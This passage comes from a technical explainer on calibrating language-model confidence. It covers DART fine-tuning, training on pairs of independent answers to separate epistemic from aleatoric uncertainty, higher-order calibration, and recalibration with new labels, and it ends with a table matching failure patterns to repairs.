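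where λ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is 0.9, most of the weight falls on the second term, which discourages changes unrelated to ambiguity. If it is 0.1, the model mainly learns the answer.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3-70B on AmbigQA. The calibration error is computed without bins, AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidence is for decisions, and F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answers and the recorded answers.

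| Method | Calibration error | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Adding a direction while the model runs | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 92 percent of the reduction in calibration error. The ambiguity directions reduce the error further, but they barely change AUC-EURO and they lower F1. The researchers define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the original model's error also depends on this definition. An answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.71, although the model gives the whole answer a probability of only 0.36.

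To test transfer, Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and applied them to TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Calibration improved there too, but the shift was fairly mild, because they used labelled TruthfulQA questions to choose among the fine-tuned versions and both datasets had four options per question. DART also returns a single confidence number, so a low value does not show whether the user should clarify the question or the system should look up the answer.

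### Training on two answers per question

A coin example shows what a second answer can add. If you know that the coin is fair, the chance of a second head after a first is 1/2. Now suppose you don't know its bias, and every probability of heads θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The first toss still has a 1/2 chance of heads. The chance of two heads is the average of θ², which is 1/3, so the chance of a second head after a first is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The first prediction is the same in both cases, so only the second shows whether you were uncertain about the coin's bias.

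Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, apply this to models. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict both, with the first visible when it predicts the second. After training, the model produces an answer y, and the system computes its probability twice, once normally and once with y already in view as the first answer. The estimated variance is

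V(y) = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

For the fair coin, V is 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/2) = 0. For the unknown coin, it is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is the variance of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between p(y) and the true probability p*(y). The gap then exceeds √(V/β) on at most a fraction β of questions. For example, if V = 0.001 and β = 0.05, p(y) is within about 0.14 of p*(y) on at least 95 percent of questions.

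A related ratio, C = p(y)/p(y after seeing y), puts an upper limit of 1 − C on how often the model gives an answer that the true process never would. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, a first head guarantees a second, so C is 1/2. The limit is then exact, because heads is impossible half the time. For the coin with unknown bias, C is 3/4, so the limit is 25 percent, although heads is almost never impossible.

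The two answers must be separate draws. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* proves that a model trained on pairs made from a single draw can estimate only total uncertainty.

If a dataset records one toss per coin and someone uses it as both the first and second toss, the two always match, even for a fair coin. The theorem in *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) therefore rules out reusing ordinary datasets with one answer per question.

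Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's estimated squared error with the actual squared error.

| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
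| One network, single labels | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| The same network design, pairs of labels | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's uncertainty estimate stayed the same while its actual error nearly tripled. Its members agreed with one another because they all had the same gaps in what they had learned.

The language test used a model with 19 million parameters, much smaller than a real chatbot, that learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Filtering its statements by C left fewer false ones than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. C can't exceed 1 for a calibrated model, but in rare cases it was 10,000 or more, usually when the model had produced a malformed statement unlike its training data. The researchers suggest rejecting answers for which C is far from 1 in either direction.

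Pair training is designed for ambiguous questions, but it can fail when the data shift. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.94 to one name for the little-known band's singer, and 0.95 after seeing that name. V is then 0.94 × 0.01 = 0.0094, so with β = 0.05 the model's probability should be within 0.43 of the true one. The true probability is 0.25, so the model is off by 0.69. A calibrated model exceeds the bound on at most 5 percent of questions like those in its training data, but there is no limit on how often it does so on questions about obscure bands.

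### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to more than two answers. In its example, a model gives a 50 percent chance that a patient needs a cast. Doctors may be evenly split on each X-ray with that prediction, or half the patients may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor judges each X-ray, the opinions split evenly in both cases. If two doctors judge each X-ray independently, they disagree on half the X-rays in the first case and on none in the second.

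Their model predicts a mixture of distributions instead of a single p. For the toss-ups, the mixture contains only the 50 percent distribution. For the clear cases, half of the mixture is the 100 percent distribution and half is the 0 percent distribution. The model is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true distributions occur in the mixture's proportions. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average H(p*) for those inputs, and its epistemic estimate equals the average KL(p* || p), where p is the mean of the mixture. These are the two parts of the total uncertainty defined at the start.

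A team can apply the method to an existing calibrated model by grouping inputs with the same prediction and learning each group's mixture from repeated labels. With k labels per input, the error in the mixture shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough for some measures of spread, such as the probability that two answers differ. Using more labels per input requires many more examples, because the number needed grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k. With ten drug classes, this factor is 100 for two labels and 100,000 for five.

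Some outcomes can be observed only once. A hospital can ask five doctors about an X-ray, but it can't observe five independent recoveries of the same patient. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that this limit is inherent in the task, since single outcomes look the same in both cases.

A weaker condition does not require repeated labels. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs with the same predicted mixture, the outcome occurs as often as the mixture's mean implies. A model fails this condition if its 50 percent predictions are right on average but too high when the mixture is narrow and too low when it is wide. Meeting the condition does not show that the mixture is correct. A model that treated every fair coin as equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed would pass, because half the tosses would land heads.

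Ahdritz and colleagues experimented on images, and the guarantee holds on average over inputs from one source. For a language model, the labels would also need grouping by meaning, and two specialists who follow the same guideline may not give independent answers.

### What new labels can restore

A guarantee established on one set of questions can fail on another, even if the answer to each question stays the same. Suppose a model can't distinguish fair coins from two-headed ones, and nine in ten of its training coins are fair. It correctly predicts heads with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, and the average squared difference between its prediction and each coin's true probability of heads is 0.0225. If nine in ten coins in use are two-headed, the model still predicts 0.55, and its estimate of that average remains 0.0225. But heads now comes up 95 percent of the time, and the actual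 average is 0.1825, about eight times as large.

Pairs of new labels can reveal the gap between the estimated probability p and the true probability p*. Each new coin is tossed twice, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, and the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) is averaged over the coins. Because the tosses are independent, chance variation cancels out and the average approaches the mean squared gap between p and p*. For fair coins with p = 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the tosses match and −0.25 when they differ, so the average approaches zero.

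Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct an estimator for yes-or-no questions. They divide each product by the model's variance estimate, find a cautious upper limit for the average ratio, and widen the intervals accordingly. With plenty of labels, the intervals for the coins above would become about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as wide. The corrected intervals are valid however poor the model is, as long as the new labels come from the same source as the questions in use.

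The hospital could do the same for the eye clinic. Suppose 60 percent of eye specialists would prescribe a certain drug class first, and the model assigns that choice a probability of 98 percent. The squared gap is 0.144. If every question were like this one, asking two specialists about each of 200 questions would estimate the squared gap with a standard error of about 0.025.

One label per question is enough to restore ordinary calibration. Nikas and colleagues compared four methods that learn a map from old confidence to new. Temperature scaling fits one number, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Beta calibration fits a more flexible curve, and isotonic regression fits any series of steps that never goes down. All four greatly reduced calibration error, and combining them with fine-tuning often reduced it further. The flexible methods generally need more labels. If 25 of 50 new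 answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 36 to 64 percent.

Adjusting the scores with an increasing function can't repair a bad ranking. If a confident right answer and a confident wrong one have the same score, they still have the same score afterward. New labels can improve the ranking only if the team uses them to train an estimator that has more information than the score, such as a probe on hidden states. Stacey and colleagues found that hidden states still carried information about errors on the new datasets they tested.

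The number of labels this takes varies between models. On questions about scientific papers, the three-direction score by Bakman and colleagues reached 0.644 for Llama 3.1-8B with 64 labels, which is nearly its full performance. For Mistral 7B, it reached only 0.383 with 64 labels and about 0.60 with 256. Perplexity scored 0.512 on the same questions without any labels.

Old labels remain useful if only the mix of questions has changed, because reweighted conformal prediction can reuse them.

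### Matching the repair to the failure

The choice of repair depends on which answers the estimator gets wrong, so the team should read a sample of those answers first. Because any repair changes the scores, the team then has to choose a new threshold and repeat the crossed test.

| Failure pattern | Repair to try first | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model confidently answers one reading of an unclear question | Compare answers to several clarifications | The clarifying model misses a reading |
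| The system withholds valid answers to open questions | Add an ambiguity classifier, or a separate threshold if the system can recognize open questions | The classifier fails in a new subject |
| The user needs probabilities, and p is far from p* | Collect two or more independent answers per question and train on them | Outcomes that happen once, or new kinds of question |
| Confidence is too high in a new subject, but the ranking is sound | Recalibrate with new labels | A further change in the questions |
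| A probe no longer ranks errors in a new subject | Retrain it on labels from that subject | Too few labels |
| The model is confidently wrong on unfamiliar questions | Report distance separately and look up distant cases | New questions that resemble familiar ones |
| The model repeats an outdated fact | Look up time-sensitive answers, whatever the score | An outdated source |
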